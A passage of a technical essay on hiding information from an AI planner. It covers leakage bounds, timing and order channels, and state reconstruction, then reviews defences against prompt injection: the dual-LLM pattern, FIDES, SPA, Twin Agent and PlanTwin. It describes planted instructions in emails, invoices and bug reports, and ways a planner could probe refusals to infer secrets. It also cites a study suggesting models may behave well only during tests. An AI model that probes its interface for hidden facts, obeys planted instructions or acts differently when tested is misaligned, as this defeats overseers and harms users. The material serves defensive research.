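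Now suppose that, for convenience, the designer lets the planner name any set of zones in one command, and the execution layer refuses if the set includes the crate's zone. The planner asks for zones 1 to 8. If the execution layer refuses, the crate is in one of those eight zones; otherwise it is in one of the other eight. Each further command halves the remaining zones, so the planner needs only four commands to find the crate, even though the refusal rule and the two possible replies are the same as before.

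*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes a standard way to measure such leaks. It compares an attacker's chance of naming the secret in one guess before and after seeing the output. Here are the chances for the crate:

| Sweeps so far | One zone per sweep | Any set of zones per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 1 | 2 in 16 | 2 in 16 |
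| 2 | 3 in 16 | 4 in 16 |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 8 in 16 |
| 4 | 5 in 16 | Certain |
| 15 | Certain | Certain |

No command list could do better than the right-hand column. Let X be the secret and p(x) its probability of being x. Before any replies, the best guess is the likeliest value, so the chance of being right is V(X) = max p(x). Let Y be the whole sequence of n yes-or-no replies, and P(y|x) the probability of the sequence y if the secret is x. After seeing y, the planner again picks the likeliest value. Its overall chance of being right is:

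V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x [p(x) P(y|x)]

Since P(y|x) is never more than 1, each term in the sum is at most V(X). There are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of n replies, so:

V(X|Y) ≤ 2ⁿ V(X)

The bound covers a planner that picks each command after seeing the earlier replies, because those replies are already part of y. It also covers replies that are sometimes wrong. Choosing commands at random doesn't help the planner, because the bound holds for every outcome of the random choices.

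The left-hand column stays below the bound because single-zone sweeps can't produce every sequence of replies. At most one sweep is refused, so n sweeps have only n + 1 possible sequences, not 2ⁿ. Meng and Smith use this kind of counting for ordinary programs. If a program involves no randomness, the number of outputs it can produce determines the most it can leak.

Checking a password is like sweeping a single zone. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that one check of a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. If yes and no were equally likely, the check would leak a full bit. A login page that revealed whether the first half of a guess was correct would be far easier to attack, for the same reason that the planner finds the crate faster with sets of zones.

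The designer can reduce the leak in several ways. The execution layer could reply "received" to every sweep request, but then the planner wouldn't know which floors were clean. The designer could also keep the crate somewhere in zones 1 to 4 and have the execution layer refuse to sweep any of them. Even a planner that knew this policy would have only a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the crate's zone, but three other floors would stay dirty. Limiting the number of replies also works, as long as the planner can finish its work before they run out.

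### Error messages and misleading averages

Error messages usually contain more than whether something failed. They may include a file name, a line of code, or the value that caused the fault, because programmers write them to help other programmers.

Suppose a faulty program prints its whole secret key, 1,000 random bits long, in one error message out of eight, and nothing useful in the other seven. On average, each message leaks 125 bits. A second program always prints only the first 125 bits of the key, so it leaks 125 bits too. But an attacker who sees one message from the first program has at least a 1 in 8 chance of knowing the whole key, while an attacker who sees one from the second still has to guess 875 bits.

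*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why mutual information can give the same figure for two systems that pose different risks. Mutual information is an average, which suits engineers who use a channel many times and care about the total. An attacker may see only one output and need only one correct guess, so the chance of guessing the secret correctly is a better measure of the risk.

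That measure also covers goals other than one exact guess. A planner might, for instance, settle for a neighbouring zone or have three guesses. The same paper cites a result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, that applies when the planner scores zero or more for each outcome. The replies then can't multiply its expected score by more than the largest factor by which they could multiply the chance of an exact guess. With n yes-or-no replies, that factor is at most 2ⁿ.

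### Correlations and the interface itself

The proof of the bound also doesn't depend on what X is. For example, the planner could be trying to guess which hospital ordered the drugs, when the hospital affects the replies only through the crate's location. The replies can still multiply the planner's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2ⁿ.

But the bound starts from the planner's chance of guessing the secret before the first reply, which may already be high. Warehouses tend to keep controlled drugs in a locked area near an office, and a language model may well have read that. Visible facts can also be correlated with hidden ones. The percept doesn't include customers' names, but if one customer collects every Thursday at six, the planner can recognise those deliveries by their timing. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded conclusions that people draw, by logic or statistics, from information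 they are allowed to have. Proving noninterference for one secret therefore doesn't protect another that the planner can infer from permitted percepts.

The interface's design can reveal facts before the planner issues any command. A command called "request pharmacist's signature" shows that the warehouse holds drugs. In *PLANTWIN*, the planner may see a file described as "restricted", which helps it plan around the file but also reveals that somebody wanted to protect it. The number of zones, the possible error codes and the instructions that explain the commands also carry information. Designers can remove some of this information by using more generic names, but not all of it, because the planner has to know what its commands do.

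### Timing and order

Suppose the execution layer replies "received" to every sweep command, then sends "ready" once it can take another. A real sweep takes two minutes and a refusal takes a second, so the planner can detect a refusal from the time between the two messages. The order of events can also reveal hidden information. If the planner orders sweeps of zones 2 and 3 together, and zone 3 finishes first today after always finishing second, something has probably delayed the work in zone 2.

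Random delays make it harder for the planner to tell refusals from completed sweeps by their timing, but don't prevent it. If the two differ by one second on average, and the delays vary with a standard deviation of ten seconds, the planner learns almost nothing from the timing of a single reply. After 1,000 replies of each kind, the uncertainty in each average falls to about a third of a second, and the difference is easy to see. Lampson made this point about noisy channels.

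Reporting at fixed times works better. If every sweep takes between two and ten minutes, and the execution layer always reports after exactly ten, the time of the report reveals nothing. The warehouse then completes six sweeps an hour instead of up to 30, which is the kind of performance penalty that Lipner objected to.

### Many turns

At one reply a minute, the planner receives 480 replies in a shift, and the bound allows the planner's chance of a correct guess to grow by a factor of 2⁴⁸⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. To find out how fast a particular interface leaks, the designer can follow Köpf and Basin and express the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. For single-zone sweeps, the planner starts with 4 bits of uncertainty about the crate's location. On average, it has 2.7 bits left after four sweeps, 1.5 after eight and 0.5 after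 twelve. A designer who wants to keep the average at or above 1.5 bits could move the crate to a random zone after every eight sweeps.

Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, studied how much can be learned from an unlimited number of questions. If the secret stays the same and each reply depends only on the secret and the current question, the most that anyone can learn depends only on which possible secrets some question can tell apart. For example, if every sweep command covers either both of zones 15 and 16 or neither, the planner can never find out which of the two contains the crate, however many sweeps it orders. Changing the command list can therefore hide something permanently, whereas most narrow replies only slow the planner down.

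Boreale and Pampaloni also compared adaptive questioning, in which the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, with a list of questions fixed beforehand. Suppose the planner can only order sweeps of "zones 1 to k", for k from 1 to 15. An adaptive planner finds the crate in 4 sweeps by halving the remaining zones each time. A fixed list needs all 15 sweeps, because only one command can distinguish each neighbouring pair of zones, such as "zones 1 to 7" for zones 7 and 8. Boreale and Pampaloni proved that a fixed list needs to be at most n times as long as the adaptive one, where n is the number of available commands. When that number is small, making the planner commit to its commands in advance delays the leak somewhat but doesn't prevent it.

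### Reconstructing the state from its history

If the hidden part of the world affects how the visible part changes, a planner may be able to work out the hidden part just by watching the visible one. Control theorists call a system observable if a series of readings is enough to determine its full state.

The standard test, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960, applies to linear systems. Let x be a list of n numbers that describes the state, A the matrix that turns each state into the next, and C the matrix that turns the state into a reading. Successive readings are then:

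Cx, CAx, CA²x, …, CAⁿ⁻¹x

These readings determine x if and only if the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of each other, have rank n, which means the readings supply n independent equations for the n unknown numbers in x. If the rank is lower, further readings won't determine x either.

For instance, a forklift moves along a straight aisle at a constant speed, so its position and speed describe its state. The designer shows the planner the position and hides the speed. The first reading is p and the second is p + v, where v is the distance travelled between readings. The planner can subtract the first from the second to get the speed, so hiding it achieved nothing. If the designer shows only the speed, every reading is v, and no number of readings reveals where the forklift started. A designer can also use the test to check that something stays hidden.

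Takens's theorem, which Floris Takens published in 1981, extends the idea to nonlinear systems. Suppose m numbers describe the state of a system, and an observer measures just one quantity at regular intervals. For almost any choice of system and quantity, 2m + 1 successive measurements determine the system's full state, including the parts the observer never measured.

The result holds only if the system follows fixed, smooth laws with no randomness and its states stay within a bounded region. The measurement must also vary smoothly and be free of noise. "Almost any" allows exceptions, too. In Edward Lorenz's simplified three-variable model of moving air, two of the variables can both change sign without affecting the third, so a record of the third can't distinguish a state from its mirror image.

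The warehouse fails to meet nearly all of these conditions. People walk in at arbitrary times, the planner keeps changing the system with its commands, and a percept with 48 values is far from a smooth measurement. Even when the theorem holds, it provides only a distorted, unlabeled copy of the system's states. An observer could notice that the warehouse has returned to an earlier state without knowing that the state was "solvent beside a heater". Takens's theorem doesn't prove that a coarse percept leaks everything, but it is a good reason not to assume that a variable stays secret because the percept omits it.

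### Following a panda without finding it

Some robotics researchers have tried to design systems that collect only enough information for the job. In 2008, Jason O'Kane introduced the problem of a robot that must track a giant panda without ever determining its exact position, so that anyone who steals the robot's data can't get the position from it. O'Kane's robot used a sensor that supplied only two bits at a time.

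A robot tracking a panda along a straight path shows how this can work and how it can fail. The robot always knows a stretch of the path that contains the panda. That stretch must be at most 10 metres long for the robot to keep up, and at least 6 metres long to protect the panda. The panda can move up to a metre in either direction between readings, so the stretch grows by 2 metres each time. The robot can pick a point on the path and find out which side of it the panda is on.

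If the stretch starts at 10 metres, it grows to 12. The robot then asks about the midpoint, which cuts the stretch to 6 metres. The stretch grows to 8, 10 and then 12 metres, and the robot asks again. The robot can repeat this cycle forever. But if the stretch starts at 9 metres, it grows to 11, which is too long. Any question divides the 11 metres into two parts, at least one of which is shorter than 6, so the robot must either lose track of the panda or risk learning too much. If the panda's minimum is 7 metres instead of 6, no starting length works, because the robot would need a stretch of at least 14 metres before it could safely ask anything.

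Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, work through every case of a problem of this kind. For each case, they either give a strategy or prove that none exists, and sometimes the answer depends on what the robot knows at the start. They show that some combinations of tracking and privacy requirements are impossible to meet whatever the robot does, and that better sensors help only up to a limit. They also connect the one-dimensional results to higher dimensions, including the flat landscape that O'Kane studied.

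Keeping a robot ignorant of a secret doesn't work when its job depends on that secret. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear site to check compliance with a treaty. The site has one of two types of reactor, and the type is secret. The robot has to find out the type, by looking for a telltale blue light, because it must take its measurement in a different place for each.

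Their solution lets the robot learn the secret but controls what an outside observer sees. They add a disclosure policy, which replaces each of the robot's actions and readings with a label, much as Saberifar and colleagues' label maps do. If "go to the left-hand point" and "go to the right-hand point" both become "go to the measuring point", the observer can't tell the type of reactor from the label.

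The observer starts with every history that could have produced the labels she saw. She discards any that are impossible in that world and, if she has a copy of the robot's plan, any that the plan would never produce. She knows whatever the remaining histories have in common, so having the plan lets her learn more. For example, if the plan goes to the left-hand point only after a second look at the light, and the labels show two looks, she can tell which reactor it is.

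This arrangement suits a planner run by someone else. The execution layer replaces the robot and the planner replaces the observer, so the planner could issue "take the measurement" and leave the execution layer to check the light. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' outside observer, the planner always knows the plan, because it wrote it. The designer therefore has to assume the better-informed observer and make both measurements take the same time. Zhang and colleagues' software finds a plan and a disclosure policy together whenever a suitable pair exists, but only for small problems. It also considers only what the observer could know for certain, so it would treat an observer who is 99% sure of the reactor type as not knowing it.

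### What language models infer from slight cues

All these results set upper limits on what the best possible reasoner could infer. An actual language model may infer less, depending largely on what it learned in training, and only experiments can show how much less.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. In the paper's example, someone complains about getting stuck on the way to work waiting for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but drivers associate hook turns with Melbourne. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of the details right with its first guess and about 95% within three. Anonymising the text with software first didn't reliably prevent this. The correct answers came from people who read the same comments, so the score measures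 how often the model matched a careful human reader and doesn't show whether it can find details that a person would miss.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested whether models can tell an artificial test from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies, and they would probably score higher.

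The second study matters more to anyone who distrusts a planner, because a planner that recognises a test could behave well only during tests. However, neither study reveals much about a planner behind a narrow interface. The models read ordinary text, which is full of word choices and local references, whereas the warehouse planner receives only a zone and a flag. The researchers also asked the models directly for the hidden fact. A planner handling deliveries might never consider the question, or might infer the answer and do nothing with it. But the planner can run experiments, which those models couldn't, by issuing commands and seeing which ones the execution layer refuses.

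## Tests of language-model planners given a filtered view

Researchers can directly test a language model that plans behind a filter. They plant attacks or secrets in its data, give it a list of tasks, and measure how many tasks it completes and how much of the planted material gets through. They have done this for two of the possible uses of a filter: shielding a trusted planner from hostile data, and hiding private data from a planner run by an outside company.

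### Two models in place of one

Many designs that shield a planner build on the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the commands, without ever reading untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, but it has no tools and can only return an answer. Ordinary software passes material between the two models.

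Suppose a user asks an assistant to send her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. The planner, which is the privileged model, issues a command to fetch the emails. The software stores them and gives the planner only a name for them, such as #emails. The planner then issues a command to send #emails to the colleague, and the software fills in the text. An instruction hidden in an email can't change either command, because the planner never receives the email's text. If the user wants a summary instead, the planner has the quarantined model write one and receives another name, #summary. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it blank, but it can't redirect the summary to a stranger.

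### Labels, variables and rules

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides only the results that would contaminate the planner's conversation, so the planner can still see harmless information.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one file, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text that draws on both. Anything that draws on untrusted data counts as untrusted.

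When a tool returns a result, the software checks it field by field. If a field has a stricter label than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. So the planner may see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

If the planner needs information about a hidden field, it sends a question to the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break this form, so the quarantined model can't output anything else. The planner may then read the answer. Once it does, the conversation's label records that the conversation contains an untrusted yes-or-no value.

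The software checks each tool call against fixed rules before running it. In its strict form, one rule allows a consequential command, such as a payment, only if neither the command nor its details depend on untrusted data. Another allows data to be sent only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. Ordinary code makes these checks, so no wording in an email can create an exception.

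### When one bit is the whole decision

A planner that sees only a name such as #emails, and not the emails themselves, can still send them to a colleague, but it can't handle data-dependent tasks, where the right next step depends on what the emails say. For example, if a user asks the assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the planner can't tell whether to create an event.

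In FIDES, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. Whatever an attacker writes in the emails, the planner receives only "yes" or "no", so the attacker can't use the answer to pass on an order to forward the whole mailbox to a particular address. If everything else the planner sees stays the same, one answer lets the attacker switch it between only two courses of action, and ten answers allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, at one bit, to free text, which has no fixed limit.

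The one-bit limit covers what the planner learns, but not the contents of the variables it passes along. After a "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details and sends them to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker can therefore choose the date and guests unless another rule checks those details.

A single bit can also decide whether the planner takes an important action. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The ratings and reviews come from outside, so somebody who gets the quarantined model to answer "yes" gets the booking. In the warehouse, the planner might ask whether a supplier's delivery note lists anything flammable before it puts a pallet beside a heater. If the pallet holds solvent, a false "no" puts it beside the heater. A yes-or-no format stops an attacker from adding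 a third option, but he can still choose between the two. The designer has to make sure that both outcomes are acceptable even when an attacker chooses.

Costa and colleagues think a yes-or-no value is unlikely to carry a successful injection, which seems right. But they left constrained answers, such as yes or no, out of their experiments because few of the test tasks needed them, so they support this claim only by reasoning.

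### How much the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested the rest of FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The attacks are instructions about which tools to use, placed in the data that tools return. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the suite targeted it. The labels therefore fitted the attacks perfectly, whereas a company that installs such a system has to guess where attacks will come from.

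Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner that reads everything and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. These are the counts after a manual review, which rejected three successes that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted against FIDES with the rules on. That scoring sometimes counts a forbidden command as a success even though the rules blocked it. The reviewers also left out attacks that only change the wording of a reply, such as one that makes the assistant heavily praise a destination, though such praise might matter to a traveller who books because of it.

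The rules provide the protection, since the basic planner also stopped every attack once they were on. Hiding data keeps the planner useful under those rules. A planner that reads one untrusted email in full loses access to many commands for the rest of the task, while one that sees only the placeholder #emails can carry on.

The average share of tasks completed across the four settings, with no attack under way, was:

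| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no rules | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic planner, rules on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Planner that sees only names, rules on | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| FIDES, no rules | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, rules on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under the same rules, FIDES has a completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. When the rules are off, hiding data from the planner lowers the completion rate by 23.7 points with GPT-4o and by only 6.3 points with o1, which is the figure Costa and colleagues report.

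FIDES's restrictions prevent the planner from completing some useful tasks. With o1, the completion rate falls from 84.0% with no protection to 60.8% with FIDES and its rules, a loss of more than a quarter of the tasks that the unprotected planner could do.

When the planner saw only names, o1 did much worse than GPT-4o, even though it is the better model. With the rules on, GPT-4o completed 44% of the travel tasks by guessing or through lenient scoring, compared with 4% for o1. GPT-4o often guessed. When asked to find the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only payment dated 1 January without seeing what the payment was for, and AgentDojo counted the answer as correct. The instructions told the planner to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 was probably better at obeying them.

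GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and newer models would make fewer mistakes with variables. But no model can complete a task that the rules forbid. Costa and colleagues classed about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. A planner that completed every task except the data-dependent ones would average about 75%, still less than the unprotected planners scored.

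In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Under the rules, this looks the same as a prompt injection, since text from an untrusted file determines where the money goes. The only difference is that the user asked for it, which gave whoever wrote the file her authority over the account. It isn't obvious that an assistant should accept that.

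### One plan and no feedback

An attacker can sometimes succeed without changing the planner's commands. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that fetches an invoice on Monday and stores the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. The assistant correctly decides to pay, but the account number on the invoice belongs to a thief. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues relaxed the rule on payments so that it checked how the planner chose the command but ignored the labels on the details. The relaxed rule would allow this payment, which the strict rule would block.

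In SPA, the planner runs once for each request, before any tool does, and writes a complete plan. The plan can contain six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Software then works out what labels the data will have at each step. It blanks out anything the user isn't allowed to see, and the whole request fails if a step would break any other rule. The planner can't revise the plan and doesn't learn the results of running it, so hostile data in those results can't affect the planning.

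Labels also follow decisions in SPA. Write C for how secret a piece of data is and I for how far the system trusts it. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if:

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

The symbol ⊑ means "no higher than". The destination must be cleared for data this secret, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. Every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition. In the plan "if the email asks for a meeting, create an event", creating the event counts as untrusted even if the user supplied every detail, because the email's content determines whether the event is created. The software therefore refuses the plan if the calendar requires trusted input. FIDES, unlike SPA, can make an exception for the single bit that records whether the email asks for a meeting. Because SPA tracks conditions, it also covers leaks through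 the choice of path, which explicit secrecy permits.

Turning on these checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 0.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed by nearly half, from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, where an attack can stay dormant until a later request, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang say completion fell mainly because legitimate work often needs untrusted data. To pay a genuine invoice, for example, the assistant has to use the account number printed on it.

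Storing results between requests worked better. A later planner sees only a description of each stored result, such as its format and what it stands for. With the checks on, it still fetched a result it needed in 89.9% of cases.

### A hundred characters of advice

A complete plan made in advance suits routine tasks better than investigations. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, runs the code, sees what breaks and changes her mind about the cause. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows feedback throughout the task but keeps it short.

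The tests use two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text, but can't act. The Safe Agent acts but doesn't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it sends only what is missing. Video compression similarly stores how a frame differs from a predicted one.

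At 8 bits a character, a 100-character hint can carry up to 800 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer, and the agents may exchange many hints during a task. The text "delete config.py" takes only 16 characters, so limiting the size of the channel no longer guarantees security. Security depends instead on an observation by Hu and colleagues that persuading the strongest recent models to misbehave usually takes a long text. They also use a language model to detect and block suspicious hints, and they remind the Safe Agent not to treat hints as orders.

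Their tests use newer models than those of Costa and colleagues:

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models with no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
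| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The bug-fixing test uses 232 real faults in published software. The untrusted text is the bug report, into which Hu and colleagues inserted an order to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. This is an extreme case of data dependence, because an agent that never learns what the report says doesn't know which bug to fix. That explains the zero in the second row. The test had no version in which the planner received yes-or-no answers, so it can't show how many more tasks the agent would have completed with a FIDES-style interface.

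GPT-5.2 followed the planted order 97% of the time in a bug report but only 10% of the time in the customer and finance tests. Programming agents are supposed to act on bug reports, which probably makes a planted order harder to recognise there. The filter is clearly still necessary with newer models.

CaMeL is an earlier system whose planner, like SPA's, writes a program from the user's request before it sees any data. Hu and colleagues gave it three attempts per task instead of the usual ten to save computing time. Its original developers reported about 35%. Twin Agent's AgentDojo average combines very different results. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on Slack tasks but rose on banking and travel tasks. The customer and finance tests contain only 60 tasks, so 3.3% is two successful attacks.

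All these attacks used fixed texts written without Twin Agent in mind. For a harder test, Hu and colleagues had another language model write hostile hints for the Safe Agent and improve them over 100 rounds using its responses. They planted an instruction in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. In a separate test, the Explore Agent always obeyed, so the attacker controlled the channel completely. The detector and the Safe Agent still stopped most attempts, but the Safe Agent carried out the malicious command in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%).

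Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, saw no further successful attacks, and concluded that the failures were random. That would give an operator little reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who filed 50 such reports would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating an attack that the rules in FIDES or SPA block doesn't help the attacker, because the code blocks it every time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no formal guarantee.

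Longer hints helped the Safe Agent finish more tasks, but they also helped attackers. Task completion was measured on only 20 of the bugs. With hints of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

The Safe Agent also reads the program's source code, which the design treats as trusted. Anyone who can plant text in the code can reach the agent without going through the hints.

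### Describing private files to an outside planner

In the tests so far, the planner could in principle read anything without harm, as long as the text didn't mislead it. When an outside company runs the planner, letting it read private text is harmful in itself, because this discloses the text to that company. Yu and colleagues built PlanTwin for this case.

For example, a developer asks for a security review of her program's login module and a comparison with its payment module. Her folder contains the two code files, a file of live access keys, and a history with her colleagues' names. PlanTwin's abstraction map reduces the folder to a description in four stages:

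- **Extraction** works out what kind of thing each file is and what someone could use it for.
- **Redaction** removes names, addresses, keys and similar items, mostly by looking for known patterns.
- **Generalisation** replaces exact values with broad ones, so that a date becomes "today", "recent" or "stale".
- **Projection** copies what remains into a fixed form that has no room for file names or free text.

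The filtered view shows that there is an authentication module, a payment module and something that holds secrets, and how they depend on each other. The planner can then request operations from a list, such as a security audit of one numbered file. Local software, which Yu and colleagues call the gatekeeper, checks and runs these requests.

The choice of operations matters as much as the filter. A planner whose only command is "process the project" has nothing useful to decide, while one that can request line 42 of a file can request all the other lines too. Yu and colleagues aim for commands that name a step in the work, such as an audit or a comparison, while local software reads the files.

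### A budget for disclosure

Any description useful enough to plan with reveals something. Security researchers call the deliberate release of a limited part of hidden information declassification. PlanTwin limits it with a budget for each file. Revealing a file's kind costs 0.5 points, its role in the project 2, its sensitivity 1, its freshness 0.5, each tag for its contents 1, each tag for its uses 0.5, and each link to another file 3. If Δ_t(o) is the cost of what the planner newly learns about file o at turn t, the gatekeeper requires:

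Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o) ≤ τ(o)

Here τ(o) is the file's budget. Repeating something the planner already knows costs nothing. Yu and colleagues give a sample description of a requirements document with three tags for contents and two for uses. At these prices it costs 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 8 points. (The description also includes the document's rough size and a confidence score, but the price list doesn't cover either.)

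They prove that the budget keeps a file hidden among others that look the same. If N₀ files fit what the planner knows at the start, the number that still fit after T turns is at least:

N_T ≥ N₀e^(−τ)

A budget of 8 gives a weak guarantee. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, a file that starts among 1,000 others could end up as the only one that fits.

The proof also requires that revealing a field use at least ln n points of the budget, where n is the number of values the field could distinguish. There are six kinds of file, so revealing the kind should use at least ln 6 ≈ 1.79 points, but the prototype deducts 0.5. Even a folder with only two kinds would require 0.69. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the system that Yu and colleagues tested. They accurately describe the budget as a practical rule and not a full guarantee.

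### What happened to the plans

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks from ten fields, such as programming, document review and database work. They compared it with sending the planner everything and with simple redaction, which removes recognisable secrets and sends the rest.

A plan's score depends on how closely the operations it requested that the gatekeeper approved match a list of expected ones. A plan that includes all three expected operations and one unnecessary one has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, which combine to a score of 0.86. The score doesn't measure whether the job got done. A set of handwritten keyword rules did fairly well without a cloud planner, scoring 0.653.

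| Planner | Everything | Simple redaction | PlanTwin | PlanTwin's loss against everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 | 17.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 1.2% |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 2.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the loss from the full pipeline as less than 2.2%, but in the main results only MiniMax stays within that figure. The 2.2% comes from a different experiment, in which Yu and colleagues switched off individual stages of the filter. With Kimi, the full filter scored 0.773 and a version without redaction scored 0.790. The difference is the loss from adding redaction to a planner that already sees only short descriptions. For someone who now sends everything to the planner, the relevant figures are those in the table. With Gemini, the filtered planner would score only slightly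 above the keyword rules.

Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for Kimi between PlanTwin and sending everything, and take this to mean that PlanTwin preserves the planner's usefulness. The test gave p = 0.079, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the two were equal. This doesn't prove that they are equal, especially with only 58 tasks in the comparison. Correcting for the number of comparisons raised p further, which reduces the risk of claiming a false difference but makes a real one easier to miss. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand and then show that the real loss is smaller.

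The scores also varied between tests. Kimi, in much the same set-up, scored 0.808 in the main comparison, 0.801 in a test of different budgets and 0.773 in the test of stages. That spread of 0.035 is as large as the gap between PlanTwin and full context, so Kimi's loss could be larger or smaller than reported.

PlanTwin still beat planning entirely on the user's own machine, where the best of six small local models scored 0.567. An outside planner that sees only descriptions therefore seems worth using for people who can't send their files.

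### Secrets that appear and facts that don't

None of the listed secrets appeared in anything that PlanTwin sent to a planner, while simple redaction let 16.5% through. Redaction caught every secret in the document-review tasks but missed 88% of those in the programming tasks, where people had written passwords and connection details into the code in forms that its patterns didn't match.

PlanTwin's score is perfect because it uses a fixed form. A password can't appear in a field that holds one of six words, and the score stayed perfect even when Yu and colleagues switched off redaction. This is an advantage over looking for secrets one by one, but the measure counts only listed items that appear in the message. It records no leak if the planner works out from "payment module" and "secret container" that the developer's company handles card payments and keeps its keys in that folder.

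Another experiment did test inference. Yu and colleagues gave an attacker one description and a pool of 15 files that it might refer to, and had the attacker pick the best match:

| What the attacker used | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% |
| Kind of file | 33.5% |
| Kind and role in the project | 78.6% |
| Kind, role, contents and sensitivity | 94.1% |

With 30 files in the pool, the attacker using all the fields still guessed correctly more than 88% of the time. The attacker knew the candidate files, which is realistic when a project closely follows a public template but much less so for a private diary. Even so, the descriptions are clearly not anonymous. They multiplied the chance of a correct guess by about 14, which requires at least 3.8 bits of information.

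Yu and colleagues conclude that PlanTwin needs its disclosure budget, because all these matches occurred without one. They didn't repeat the experiment with the budget switched on, so nobody knows how much it helps. A very tight budget harms the plans. Cutting it to a quarter of the normal level reduced the score from 0.801 to 0.513, while cutting it to three quarters left the score unchanged.

Long sessions use up whatever protection the budget gives. When the same files stayed in use across 58 tasks, the planner used the whole budget in every field of work, and the gatekeeper withheld eight files altogether. The average score barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score on programming tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520. An attacker who has watched such a session knows as much as the budget will ever allow, so the matching experiment would be most informative then.

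### A planner that works against its limits

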